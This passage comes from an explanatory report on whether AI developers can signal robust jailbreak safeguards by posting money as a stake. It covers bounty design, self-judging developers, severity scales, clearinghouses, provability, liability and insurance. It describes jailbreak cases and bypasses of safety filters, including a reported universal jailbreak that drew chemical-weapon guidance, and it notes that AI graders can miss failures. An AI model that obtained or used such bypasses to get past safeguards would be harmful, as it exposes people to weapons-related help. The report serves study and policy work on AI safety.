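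The contest never tested any of this. It began with a warm-up against three fixed kinds of attack. According to the *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* page, an entry from December 2019 scored perfectly, and the organisers were checking it and preparing to launch the full contest. The code in the project's repository, Open Philanthropy's *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, has not changed since September 2020, and there is no sign that anyone staked a defence.

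The perfect scores are weak evidence on their own. Brown and colleagues had warned that people would tailor their entries to the fixed attacks, and showed how with a few lines of code that stopped two of the three attacks without solving the underlying problem. They wanted the open contest so that attackers could adapt to each defence.

### Why the developers who stake may not have the safest systems

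The developers most willing to stake may be the most overconfident. Carlini, one of the contest's designers, has spent years studying whether published defences work, and in *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving?* calls the rate at which leading conferences accept broken defences "concerning". One reason Carlini gives is that proper evaluation is difficult, especially for people who aren't used to thinking like attackers. The researchers who published defences risked their reputations on work they had tested themselves, and many were wrong.

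Self-selection makes such errors worse. Suppose ten developers have equally good systems, each with a 20% chance of losing a stake. Half of them underestimate the chance at 5%, and half overestimate it at 35%. If being believed is worth $2 million, a $20 million stake is worth posting only for a developer that puts its chance of losing at 10% or less, so only the five optimists post. An outsider would infer that the staked systems are safer, when the only difference is that their developers are more optimistic. Each optimist expects to lose $1 million but loses $4 million on average.

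A developer can also mislead outsiders by staking only its best-protected product. CrowdStrike's warranty covers customers of its managed service, whose defences CrowdStrike staff help to run, and is not sold separately. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty covered the model in a single desktop app. Such limits are reasonable if the developer states them clearly, but the stake is evidence about other products only if they have the same safeguards.

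The developer may even arrange to win its own prize. Suppose a developer with a fragile system is considering staking $10 million as a prize for the first person to find a universal jailbreak. Normally it would expect to lose $5 million, so it would not post the stake. But its own staff know the system better than outsiders do. The developer could pass any jailbreak they found to a friend, who would return the prize money after winning. If the friend beat the real attackers four times out of five, the developer's expected loss would fall to $1 million, which would make posting the stake worthwhile.

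The trick works best if claims stay secret, since a public claim would reveal that the system was fragile. The non-disclosure agreements in developers' private bounties would make the trick easier to hide. Brown and colleagues barred people associated with their contest from winning prizes and let the review board withhold prizes for cheating. A large AI stake would need similar rules and someone independent to check who the winner was.

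Strong companies may also see no reason to post a stake. The three endpoint products with the most ratings in Woods's sample had no warranty, and products with and without a warranty had the same median rating of five stars. Inferring from a missing warranty that a product was bad, as Grossman's theory would suggest, would have been a mistake.

An outsider who chooses the system with the larger stake may choose the less robust one if some developers need outsiders' trust more than others. Suppose an unknown developer with a fragile system would gain $8 million from being believed, while an established developer with a robust system would gain only $300,000 because most of its customers already trust it. The unknown developer would stake up to $16 million, and the established one up to $6 million.

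### How competition can shrink the promises

Even honest developers that know their own systems well might promise too little. Choi and Spier (2010), in *Should Consumers be Permitted to Waive Products Liability?*, model a market in which firms compete on price and on stipulated damages, which a firm promises to pay a customer if its product causes harm. Customers cannot see how much a firm spends on safety but can infer it from the promise, as in Woods and Simpson's model. Firms cannot tell which customers are more likely to have an accident.

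Suppose developers sell AI agents to businesses, and a hijacked agent costs the business $100,000. Half the customers are careful about what they connect to the agent, and half are careless. An extra safeguard costs the developer $600 per customer and reduces the chance of a hijacking from 2% to 1% for careful customers and from 6% to 5% for careless ones.

A developer that promises to cover the full loss will add the safeguard, because it saves $1,000 in average payouts for each customer. Those payouts then average $1,000 for a careful customer and $5,000 for a careless one. The developer cannot tell the two apart, so it charges everyone $3,600, which covers the $3,000 average and the safeguard. (The example leaves out the other costs of providing the agent.)

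A rival now promises to cover only half the loss and charges $1,600. It doesn't add the safeguard, since that would cost $600 and save it only $500. Careful customers switch because they save $2,000 on the price and take on a 2% chance of an unreimbursed $50,000 loss, which averages $1,000. The rival makes an average profit of $600 on each. Careless customers stay because they would save the same $2,000 but bear an average loss of $3,000. The first developer now charges $3,600 for customers who cost it $5,600, so it cannot continue.

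The careful customers knew that the cheaper agent was less safe and were still right to buy it, because they no longer had to subsidise the careless ones. But the market lost a safeguard that would have cost $600 per careful customer and prevented an average of $1,000 of harm to each. Choi and Spier show that a market like this can never settle on a single contract for everyone. If it settles at all, and both kinds of customer are worth serving, high-risk customers get full cover, while low-risk customers get less cover and a less safe product.

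If AI works this way, developers throughout the industry could be making small promises to attract the customers who are cheapest to cover, so small promises would not show that developers doubted their safeguards. The argument applies more to warranties than to jailbreak prizes, which go to the attacker and so do not appeal to one kind of customer more than another. It also depends on developers being unable to identify careless customers. A developer that could see how each business had set up its agent could charge the careless ones more and would have less reason to cut its cover.

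As a remedy, Choi and Spier propose making manufacturers liable for losses their contracts don't cover and barring customers from waiving that liability. Then a developer could no longer cut its price by promising less, so it would have a reason to restore the safeguard. But outsiders would learn less from the promises, because every developer would have to cover its customers' losses in full.

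## Who decides that the safeguards have failed

A developer loses its stake only if someone rules that the safeguards have failed, so the choice of judge can matter as much as the size of the stake. In the running example, being believed is worth $2 million, and a developer with a fragile system won't post a $10 million stake because it has a 50% chance of losing it. Suppose this developer judges claims itself and rejects nine out of ten valid ones. Its chance of losing the stake falls to 5%, the same as for an honest developer with a robust system, and its expected loss falls from $5 million to $500,000. Both developers will then post the stake, and changing its size won't separate them.

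A judge who upholds bad claims can deter even honest developers from posting a stake. Suppose an outside judge recognises every real failure, but also has a one in four chance of upholding a claim when the safeguards have held. The chance of losing the stake rises from 5% to about 29% for the robust system, and from 50% to about 63% for the fragile one. The range of stakes that only the robust system's developer would post shrinks from $4–40 million to about $3.2–7 million, so even that developer would refuse to post $10 million. An honest developer therefore has a reason to want a narrow trigger or to judge claims itself, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is being cautious or dishonest.

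### Developers as judges of their own safeguards

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic still judged claims in their weapons-related jailbreak bounties themselves, using unpublished criteria. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that a jailbreak one developer considers extremely serious might barely interest another. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, commenters on the technology forum Hacker News objected that participants had no recourse if the company rejected their work. FAR.AI, which has contacts at many developers, found that these developers listened to its reports but disputed how serious the jailbreaks were and set their own timetables for fixing them.

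A researcher can normally publish a rejected claim and let others judge it. Guninski did this with qmail, so outsiders could read both his claim and Bernstein's reasons for refusing to pay. The AI bounties rule this out. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". If either company announced that nobody had won a prize, outsiders could not tell whether nobody had broken the safeguards or the company had rejected a valid claim.

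Barton-Cooper and Gleave give no example of either company rejecting a valid bounty claim, and Anthropic paid for a borderline one in its February 2025 challenge. But these prizes were small, and a developer deciding whether it has lost $10 million would have a much stronger reason to find fault with the claim.

A developer might also worry about lawsuits. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting their models' risks because the records could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this fear may lead developers to ignore reports of jailbreaks. If so, it would also make them reluctant to concede a stake, since the payment would be a record that the safeguards had failed.

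Researchers had even less recourse with developers that excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. Google said it did so because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relied on the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. When they tried Google's buttons, they found no way to describe a jailbreak method and no guarantee of a response. SpaceXAI directs researchers to an email address. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak and included evidence that the model had given guidance on making a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

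Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. If a researcher publishes a jailbreak before the developer has blocked it, criminals can use it, and the answers it produced may remain dangerous even after it is blocked. Detailed grading criteria could also show attackers which parts of an answer matter most.

Most of these reasons justify a delay rather than permanent silence. Anthropic's unpaid program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 accepts reports from anyone, without a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to government pressure after the June dispute over Fable 5, since Anthropic kept its weapons program closed. Transluce, an independent evaluator of AI systems, takes a similar approach in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It tells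 developers about severe flaws, such as universal jailbreaks, before making them public, but keeps its right to publish.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let developers keep prompts and harmful answers secret, as long as researchers could describe their work in general terms once the flaw was fixed or a set period had passed. Outsiders would then at least learn that someone had made a claim and whether the developer had accepted it.

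### What counts as a serious jailbreak

Even honest judges can disagree about whether a failure matters. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes one such disagreement between the US government and Anthropic, after Amazon researchers reported a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic called the bypass "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Officials said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner" and thought the bypass was serious enough to restrict access to the model.

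Anthropic argued that weaker models could do the same tasks. It also said that it sets its filters to block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the reported method got past the filters only within that margin.

If Anthropic had staked $10 million on nobody jailbreaking Fable 5, both it and the researchers could have claimed to be right. The researchers had obtained an answer that the filters should have blocked, but Anthropic said the answer gave attackers nothing new. If every such bypass counted, a developer with robust safeguards would lose its stake over trivial failures, but if only "serious" jailbreaks counted, the parties would argue about which ones were serious.

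Anthropic has been drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic bases the level on four scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
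- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which the judge may raise but not lower. A jailbreak with no capability gain stays at level 0 whatever its other scores, unless the judge raises it.

Anthropic designed the scale to help developers and governments decide how urgently to respond. If a contract used it to decide when a developer loses its stake, the outcome would depend partly on what other tools can do. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. This would have been a serious jailbreak in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects it. Similarly, if a rival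 released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of the first developer's model would add less to what attackers could already do. The first developer would become less likely to lose its stake even though its own safeguards had not improved. A contract could avoid this by fixing the date at which the judge must assess what other tools can do.

The discoverability score would create a different problem. A technique that is already public gets full marks, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero, so a researcher who reported a jailbreak privately might have a weaker claim to the stake than one who published it first. The score helps a developer decide how quickly to act, but a contract for a stake should leave it out.

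The rule against lowering a level only partly protects claimants, since a developer that wanted to avoid paying could give low scores from the start. Anthropic reviews the Fable 5 submissions itself.

In November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed a jailbreak rating modelled on the standard scores for software flaws. If developers adopted a common scale, outsiders could compare their stakes more easily. A developer that staked $10 million on all jailbreaks at level 2 or above would clearly be promising more than one that staked $10 million on level 4 alone. But the companies would have written the scale that measures their own safeguards, and somebody would still have to apply it.

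### An independent judge

In March 2025, Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, called for a central body to pass reports of AI flaws to every company affected. Researchers often told only one developer about a flaw that several shared, or told nobody. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would also grade the reports. It would work as follows:

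1. Researchers would submit jailbreaks at any time of year, after the clearinghouse had checked who they were.
2. The clearinghouse would grade each jailbreak against one set of criteria, with outside specialists checking the most serious cases.
3. It would notify all affected developers and the relevant parts of government at once, and give the developers a limited time to respond.
4. It would then pay the researcher, help them publish, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the fixes took.

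The model is CERT/CC, a center that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. No software company can suppress a report to it indefinitely. FLARE-AI, a reporting tool that university researchers released in July 2026, already sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, but AI developers can choose whether to take part.

A clearinghouse would solve much of the problem of developers judging themselves, and outsiders could see from its figures how often researchers had broken each model. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that participating developers jointly fund the rewards, which would weaken any signal from the money. Suppose five developers share the cost of every reward equally. A developer with a fragile system and a 50% chance of triggering a $10 million payment would expect to pay $1 million for its own failures instead of $5 million. Being believed is worth $2 million to it,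 so it would join. For the reward to work as a stake, the developer whose safeguards failed would have to pay all of it.

CNAS would have the government decide whether safeguards have failed. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency to reproduce reported jailbreaks, try them on other models and assess how serious they are. They would consider how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, whether it keeps working in long conversations and agent tasks, how dangerous the results are, and how many people could obtain the jailbreak.

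These agencies don't depend on AI developers for revenue, and they can handle dangerous material. But the government may have its own interest in the verdict. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 before anyone had settled how serious the jailbreak was. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested the model's original and updated safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the same agencies had been judging a $10 million claim, a ruling for Anthropic could have embarrassed the department, and a ruling against the company could have looked like an attempt to justify the restriction.

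A developer could make its judgments more credible without waiting for a new institution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend that it publish its criteria and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only if its leadership signed off, and it would have to count the case in its published statistics. That may be enough for a $50,000 bounty, because a reputation for cheating researchers would hurt the developer more than paying the prize. With $10 million at stake, the expert's decision would need to be binding, and a third party should already hold the money.

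### Triggers that need no judge

Some triggers leave no room for argument because software can check them. In the Freysa game, the forbidden act was a transfer of cryptocurrency, so a successful attack paid the winner automatically and left a public record. Other triggers need progressively more judgment:

| Trigger | How to establish it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Money left an account | Check the transaction record | Any failure that doesn't move the money |
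| The operator ran a different model from the one it promised | Re-run a sample of requests and compare the results | Dangerous answers from the promised model |
| The model answered a fixed list of forbidden questions | Compare the answers with criteria set in advance | Dangerous questions that aren't on the list |
| An answer gave real help to a weapon-maker | Ask experts to assess the answer | Little in principle, but experts may disagree and cannot publish their reasoning |

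The last trigger is the closest to what the public cares about and the hardest for software to check. An answer may be confident and detailed but wrong, or correct but no more helpful than a textbook. Whoever decides needs to know the subject and what the weapon-maker could have found elsewhere.

A developer could replace the question of whether its safeguards have failed with one that software can answer. For example, its filters could guard a harmless random code, and the developer could forfeit its stake to anyone who submitted the code. Nobody could dispute the result, but it might reveal little about whether the filters would block help with weapons. Filters for dangerous subjects have to recognise many different questions and answers, and they could fail badly at this while still blocking one short code. Similarly, nobody recovered the secret messages in Telegram's contests, even though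 researchers found other weaknesses in the encryption.

The second trigger in the table is already in use. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) studies services whose operators run AI models for paying users and post cryptocurrency as a stake. An operator could save money by secretly running a cheaper model than the one it promised. To prevent this, a verifier re-runs a random sample of requests. If the results don't match, the operator loses part of its stake, a penalty known as slashing.

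The verifier can re-run the promised model and compare its answers with the operator's without understanding them. Because this check does not assess whether the answers are safe, slashing does not protect against jailbreaks. If a user tricks the promised model into giving dangerous instructions, the re-run should produce the same instructions, and the operator keeps its stake.

Re-running requests could still help outsiders interpret the results of a jailbreak contest. A developer might enter a version of its system with stronger safeguards than the one it sells, and a verifier with access to both could re-run requests to check whether they match. The developer of a closed model would have to trust the verifier with a copy.

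Shang and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual method of setting the size of these stakes, which compares the saving from cheating once with the expected penalty. Suppose an operator has staked $1,000, the verifier checks 1% of requests, and anyone it catches loses 20% of their stake. The expected penalty is then $2, enough to deter an operator who would save up to $2 by cheating. Once the operator has been caught, however, only $800 remains at stake and the expected penalty falls to $1.60. If cheating still saves $2, it pays to cheat every time from then on. Using figures for three real services, Shang and colleagues estimate that a persistent cheat would earn about 1.5% to 8% more than an honest operator.

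A jailbreak stake that paid out a fifth of its remaining value for each successful claim would have the same weakness. After three claims, a $10 million stake would be down to about $5.1 million, and the next jailbreak would cost the developer about $1 million, compared with $2 million for the first. Taking the whole stake on the first successful claim would close this gap. Alternatively, the contract could require the developer to top up the stake after each claim.

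### When a failure is hard to prove

Where software cannot check the trigger, some real failures will go unproved. *Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) examines how this limits promises of compensation in expert services such as law, auditing and radiology. AI lets any provider easily produce a convincing report, so a polished report no longer shows that its author is competent. A provider can instead promise to pay the client if the work turns out to be wrong.

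Let v be the client's loss from a failure, L the promised payment, and θ the provability, meaning the chance that a failure, once it has happened, is established and paid for. After a failure the client receives θL on average. To cover the whole loss, this must be at least v, so

L ≥ v / θ

The required payment does not depend on the chance of failure, because that chance scales the client's expected loss and expected payment equally. If a failure would cost the client $1 million and the client has an 80% chance of proving it, the provider must promise at least $1.25 million. The extra $250,000 makes up for the failures that the client cannot prove.

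Two limits may prevent the provider from making that promise. It cannot credibly promise more than it can pay, and courts may refuse to enforce a payment that is too large compared with the loss. Bauer writes m for the largest multiple of the loss that a court will enforce. The promise can work only if

v / θ ≤ the smaller of the provider's means and m × v

In the United States, courts ask whether the agreed payment is reasonable compared with the loss, so Bauer sets m at about 1. A client with a $1 million loss could then enforce a promise of about $1 million, which is $250,000 too little, however rich the provider is. English courts ask whether the payment is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the contract performed, which usually allows a larger payment. The table shows how large a promise courts would enforce for a $1 million loss, using Bauer's central values.

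| Jurisdiction | m | Largest enforceable promise | Enough if θ = 0.8 ($1.25m)? | Enough if θ = 0.61 ($1.64m)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 1 | $1m | No | No |
| Austria | 1.5 | $1.5m | Yes | No |
| England | 3 | $3m | Yes | Yes |
| Germany, negotiated business contracts | 10 | $10m | Yes | Yes |

As contracts grow, the provider's ability to pay becomes a tighter limit than the law. If an English firm could pay at most $3 million, the law would be the tighter limit only when the client's possible loss was below $1 million. Many professional firms rely on insurance to pay such claims, so Bauer expects the new AI exclusions to reduce what they can credibly promise.

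The last column of the table shows what can happen when an AI model helps to decide whether another model failed. Research that Bauer cites found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against roughly a third by chance. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors. If the reviewing model shares the blind spots of the model under review, it will tend to miss the very failures it is supposed to detect. Bauer expresses this as

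θ = θ₀ × (1 − ξκ)

Here θ₀ is the provability with an independent reviewer, κ is the share of failures that models have in common, and ξ is the chance that the reviewer shares the blind spot behind such a failure. With θ₀ at 0.8, κ at 0.6 and ξ at 0.4, provability falls to about 0.61, and the provider must promise $1.64 million.

Better record-keeping can raise θ₀ but doesn't reduce the shared blind spots, so even if θ₀ were 1, provability in this example would be only 0.76. Bauer therefore recommends that the reviewing model come from a different provider and have different training data. That may help less than it seems, because other research Bauer cites found hidden similarities even between different model families.

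Bauer's formulas assume that the promise must compensate the client fully, which makes sense when the client cannot influence the result. If careless clients caused some failures, a smaller promise would be normal. The model also treats provability as fixed, but a client with more money at stake would work harder to prove a failure, so a smaller promise would be enough. Many of the numbers are assumed or only loosely based on data. Nobody can observe ξ directly, because providers don't disclose which models they use. Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm and is writing a book on the subject.

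The argument about shared blind spots applies well to AI safeguards. Some jailbreaks succeed because an AI filter fails to recognise a dangerous request or answer. If the developer uses a similar model to judge claims, that model may make the same mistake and reject a valid claim. Shared blind spots may partly explain why FAR.AI's automated graders missed some successful jailbreaks. A human expert, or a mechanical check like the one in Freysa, would avoid the problem.

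The minimum promise of v/θ applies to a warranty that compensates customers, but not to a jailbreak prize, which goes to the attacker. The smallest prize that excludes a fragile developer depends on what the developer gains from being believed, but provability affects it in the same way. In the running example, this prize is $4 million if a judge recognises every failure, $5 million if provability is 0.8, and $10 million if it is 0.4.

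The legal limit may matter less for prizes too. Bauer notes that the English rule covers only payments triggered by a breach of contract, and a developer that rewards someone for finding a jailbreak is paying for a service. A developer that instead promised its customers $10 million if anyone found a universal jailbreak could face the limit. If a researcher found the jailbreak before any criminal did, the customers might have lost nothing, and a court that enforced only a small multiple of their loss would award them almost none of the $10 million.

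## How stakes compare with the harm a deployed system can do

A $10 million stake would be 200 times OpenAI's reward for breaking its biology safeguards, but small compared with the damage a dangerous AI system could do. That gap may matter less if the stake is only meant to distinguish robust systems from fragile ones, which can take much less money than making developers careful or compensating the people they harm.

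### Three sizes of stake

Suppose a safeguard failure could lead to a disaster that costs other people $10 billion. The developer would have a 50% chance of having to pay for it, because the victims might be unable to prove that its system was involved.

| Purpose of the stake | Size needed | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate robust systems from fragile ones | More than V/q_F | Just over $4m |
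| Compensate the victims | The harm | $10bn |
| Deter the developer from taking excessive risks | The harm divided by the chance of having to pay | $20bn |

The deterrent has to be larger than the harm because the developer expects to escape payment half the time. If it had only $10 billion at stake, a disaster that did $10 billion of harm would cost it $5 billion on average, and it would treat the risk as half as serious as it is.

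The $4 million from the running example ($2 million divided by 0.5) is 0.04% of the harm. It can be this small because a fragile developer's gain from bluffing need not depend on how much damage its system could do. If the possible harm were $100 billion, a stake of just over $4 million would still separate robust developers from fragile ones.

Outsiders can learn from such a stake even if it protects no one. Suppose the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and an extra safeguard would halve that chance for $2 million a year. The safeguard would save the public an average of $5 million a year. It would save the developer the same amount if $20 billion were at stake, so the developer would install it. With only $4 million at stake, the developer would save $1,000 a year, far less than the $2 million it would spend.

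A developer that stakes money on its system resisting jailbreaks loses the stake when someone proves a jailbreak, whether or not anyone is hurt. That gives the developer a separate reason to improve its safeguards, but only against jailbreaks that people are likely to find and report.

### From a test to a million attempts

A system can pass a demanding test and still fail after release because many more people try to break it. If each attempt to break the safeguards succeeds with probability r, and attempts are independent, the chance that the safeguards survive n attempts is (1 − r)^n. Safeguards that fail once per million attempts would survive a contest of 10,000 attempts about 99% of the time. Over a million attempts, they would have a 63% chance of failing at least once.

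| Failure rate | Chance of surviving 10,000 attempts | Chance of surviving 100,000 attempts | Chance of at least one failure in a million attempts | Average failures in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | Almost 0% | Almost 100% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 37% | Almost 100% | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 90% | 63% | 1 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.9% | 99% | 10% | 0.1 |

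A contest of 10,000 attempts can barely distinguish a system that fails once in 100,000 attempts from one that fails once in 10 million, although the weaker system will fail 100 times as often in use. To be 95% confident that safeguards fail less than once per million attempts, testers would need about three million attempts without a failure, whereas Anthropic's public cyber round had about 100,000 attempts.

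Real attempts are not independent. Contest participants may be more skilled than most people who misuse a released model, which would make the contest the harder test. But attackers have longer to work on a released model, and they can share what they learn.

Sharing a jailbreak matters most when it is universal, because one discovery can lead to thousands of harmful answers, and losses with a single cause are correlated. Suppose one attempt in a million finds such a jailbreak, and other people use it 1,000 times before the developer blocks it. Over a million attempts, there is a 37% chance of no harmful answers and a 63% chance of 1,000 or more. If harmful answers occurred independently at the same average rate, there would nearly always be between 900 and 1,100.

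The developer, however, loses its stake only once. If each of the 1,000 uses did $1 million of damage, the total would be $1 billion, and a $10 million stake would amount to $10,000 per use.

### What a $35,000 bounty can signal

Anthropic's recent top rewards for jailbreaks have ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November. At that rate, the company takes in $35,000 about every 16 seconds.

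Even ten such payouts would cost less than three minutes of revenue, so the offer, like OpenAI's $50,000 reward, is weak evidence that the safeguards are robust.

A stake would have to be much larger to separate robust developers from fragile ones. Suppose being believed raised Anthropic's revenue by 1% for one quarter, or $170 million, and half of that was profit. Being believed would then be worth $85 million, and a fragile developer would stake up to $170 million, nearly 5,000 times the $35,000 reward.

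From a start-up with $100,000 in the bank, an offer of $35,000 would be much stronger evidence of the developer's own confidence.

### A stake that paid 2% of the loss

In March 2023, Sherlock lost a much larger stake on the security of someone else's software. It had audited the code of Euler Finance, a cryptocurrency lending service, and sold Euler cover against attacks that exploited flaws in the code. A thief took about $197 million. According to The Block's *Crypto auditor Sherlock to pay out $4.5 million to Euler Finance* (2023), Sherlock agreed to pay $4.5 million, or 2.3% of the loss.

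The advertised limit was higher, at $7 million according to The Block and $10 million according to Euler Labs' *War & Peace* (2024), an account by one of Euler's founders. But another term limited the cover in proportion to the pool of money backing Sherlock's promises. Euler later listed about $4.4 million received from Sherlock. Sherlock did not bear all of that itself, as Nexus Mutual's *Euler Finance Exploit* records a $1 million payment to Sherlock on a policy that covered part of its losses.

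Sherlock's stake was probably a sincere signal. Euler Labs says the auditor was "strongly incentivised to get it right" because it would have to pay if it missed a flaw, but it still missed one. The flaw was in a fix for a smaller problem that a researcher had reported through Euler's bounty program. It went unnoticed from July 2022 until the theft eight months later, while Euler offered up to $1 million for critical flaws. (The Block mentions a $500,000 bounty offered by Sherlock.) Even the $1 million reward was only 0.5% of what the thief took.

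Euler's users got their money back, mostly from the thief rather than from the stake. After three weeks of negotiation and investigation, the thief had returned assets worth about $240 million, more than the original loss because cryptocurrency prices had risen. If a jailbroken model helped someone build a weapon that killed people, the harm would be irreversible.

### Developers that cannot pay

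Sherlock's contract limited what it had to pay. Bankruptcy similarly limits what any company pays when it causes more harm than it can cover. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this limit affects behaviour. Someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because that is the most they can lose. A power company with $100 million in assets may therefore build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on safety.

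Let x be the cost of taking care, p(x) the chance of an accident given that care, h the harm, and y the company's assets. The best level of care for society minimises the total cost of care and accidents:

x + p(x)h

But a company that is liable for the harm can lose no more than its assets, so it minimises

x + p(x) × the smaller of y and h

The $2 million safeguard discussed earlier halves a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster. A developer with $500 million in assets would save an average of only $250,000 a year by installing it, even if the courts were certain to hold the developer liable. The safeguard would be worth its cost only to a developer with at least $4 billion in assets.

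That calculation assumes strict liability, under which the developer owes damages however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts considered the safeguard part of reasonable care, installing it would eliminate the developer's liability instead of halving the chance of having to pay, and a developer with $2 billion would find it worthwhile. Shavell accordingly found that a lack of assets reduces the incentive to take care by less under negligence than under strict liability. But a careful developer would pay nothing for the harm it still caused, so it would have too little reason not to deploy the system.

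A developer cannot credibly promise more than it can pay, as Bauer found with professional firms. If the possible harm exceeds its assets, it also has little reason to buy full insurance voluntarily. If the person in Shavell's example, who has $30,000 in assets, bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

### Requiring proof that a developer can pay

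Governments often require companies to have a minimum level of assets or insurance before they do something dangerous, such as transporting hazardous waste. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) points out that an asset requirement keeps out companies that could not pay for the harm they might cause, but also excludes some whose work is worth the risk. The best requirement in Shavell's model is therefore always lower than the full harm. A rule that every AI developer must have $10 billion would exclude many small companies, including some with excellent safeguards.

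Compulsory insurance excludes fewer companies because they only have to afford the premium. Shavell gives the example of a person with $100,000 in assets who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person would pay $1,000 on average. A policy covering $500,000 would cost $5,000, so the person must take more of the risk into account when deciding whether to go ahead.

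Whether insurance also makes people more careful depends on what the insurer can observe. Without insurance, lowering the chance of harm by a tenth of a percentage point saves the person $100 on average. With the $500,000 policy, it cuts the premium by $500 if the insurer notices. If the insurer doesn't notice, the person may take less care than they would without insurance. Compulsory insurance could therefore weaken AI safeguards if insurers cannot tell robust ones from fragile ones.

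Shavell's earlier paper considers other remedies, each with drawbacks. Safety regulation works only as well as the regulator understands the risk. Criminal penalties can deter people who have no money to lose, but they are costly to impose. Courts can also hold a parent company liable for its subsidiary, which helps if the parent has money and can control the subsidiary.

### Charging for the risk in advance

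Some disasters would be too large for any insurer. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government cover them and charge developers for the risk they create. Developers who train models using more than a certain amount of computing power would have to participate and pay a fee for each training run.

If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $10 million. A safeguard that halved the chance would cut the fee by $5 million, so a developer with only $500 million would still gain by spending $2 million on it. The developer pays the fee before anything goes wrong, so its inability to pay for the disaster no longer weakens its incentives.

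The government would have to estimate the chance of disasters that have never happened. Trout suggests surveying experts, including the developers, and rewarding their answers with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts how the others will answer. The method pays most for answers that are more common than the group predicted. An expert who expects most others to be honest does best by being honest too, and nobody has to wait for a disaster to score the answers.

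Developers would still want to understate the risk to lower their fees. Trout would make sure most of the experts were independent, and could leave out a developer's own estimate when calculating its fee. The government would fine participants who coordinated their answers. It would spend some of the fees on safety research, adding the most to projects that attracted many contributors. Trout acknowledges that these methods need more testing.

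Outsiders could also learn from the fees which systems were robust, but only if the fees reflected each developer's safeguards. Trout criticises the American nuclear program for setting fees by a plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to run it more safely. Yet Trout's sample survey question is about how likely an AI trained with a given amount of computing power is to cause a disaster. If the answer alone determined the fee, developers would pay the same for robust and fragile systems trained with the same amount of computing power. For a disaster that threatened human survival, the government would be judgment-proof as well.

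### Penalties for near misses

Another way to deal with disasters that nobody could pay for is to penalise smaller failures that suggest one was possible. Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a limited harm that is correlated with an uninsurable one. If there were 1,000 such incidents for every $10 billion disaster, damages of $10 million per incident would make developers bear the average cost of the disaster without waiting for it to happen.

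Trout raises several objections. American courts have never used punitive damages this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. Warning incidents may be hard to identify, and juries would have little basis for estimating how closely an incident was related to a possible catastrophe. With the penalties so hard to predict, developers might find it safer to spend money on lawyers than on safeguards.

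A stake on jailbreaks resembles Weil's penalty because the developer pays before any disaster occurs. It avoids some of the uncertainty because the contract fixes the trigger and the amount in advance. If one universal jailbreak in 1,000 led to a $10 billion disaster, the expected harm from each would be $10 million. If each jailbreak had a 50% chance of leading to a payment, a $20 million stake would make the developer's expected payment equal to that harm. In the running example, only the developer of a robust system would post a stake this large, so it could inform outsiders as well as deter the developer.

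But if one jailbreak in ten led to such a disaster, the stake would have to be $2 billion, and even the robust developer would refuse to post it voluntarily. Nobody knows the real proportion. A $20 million stake also would not compensate the victims.

### Proposed laws on who should pay

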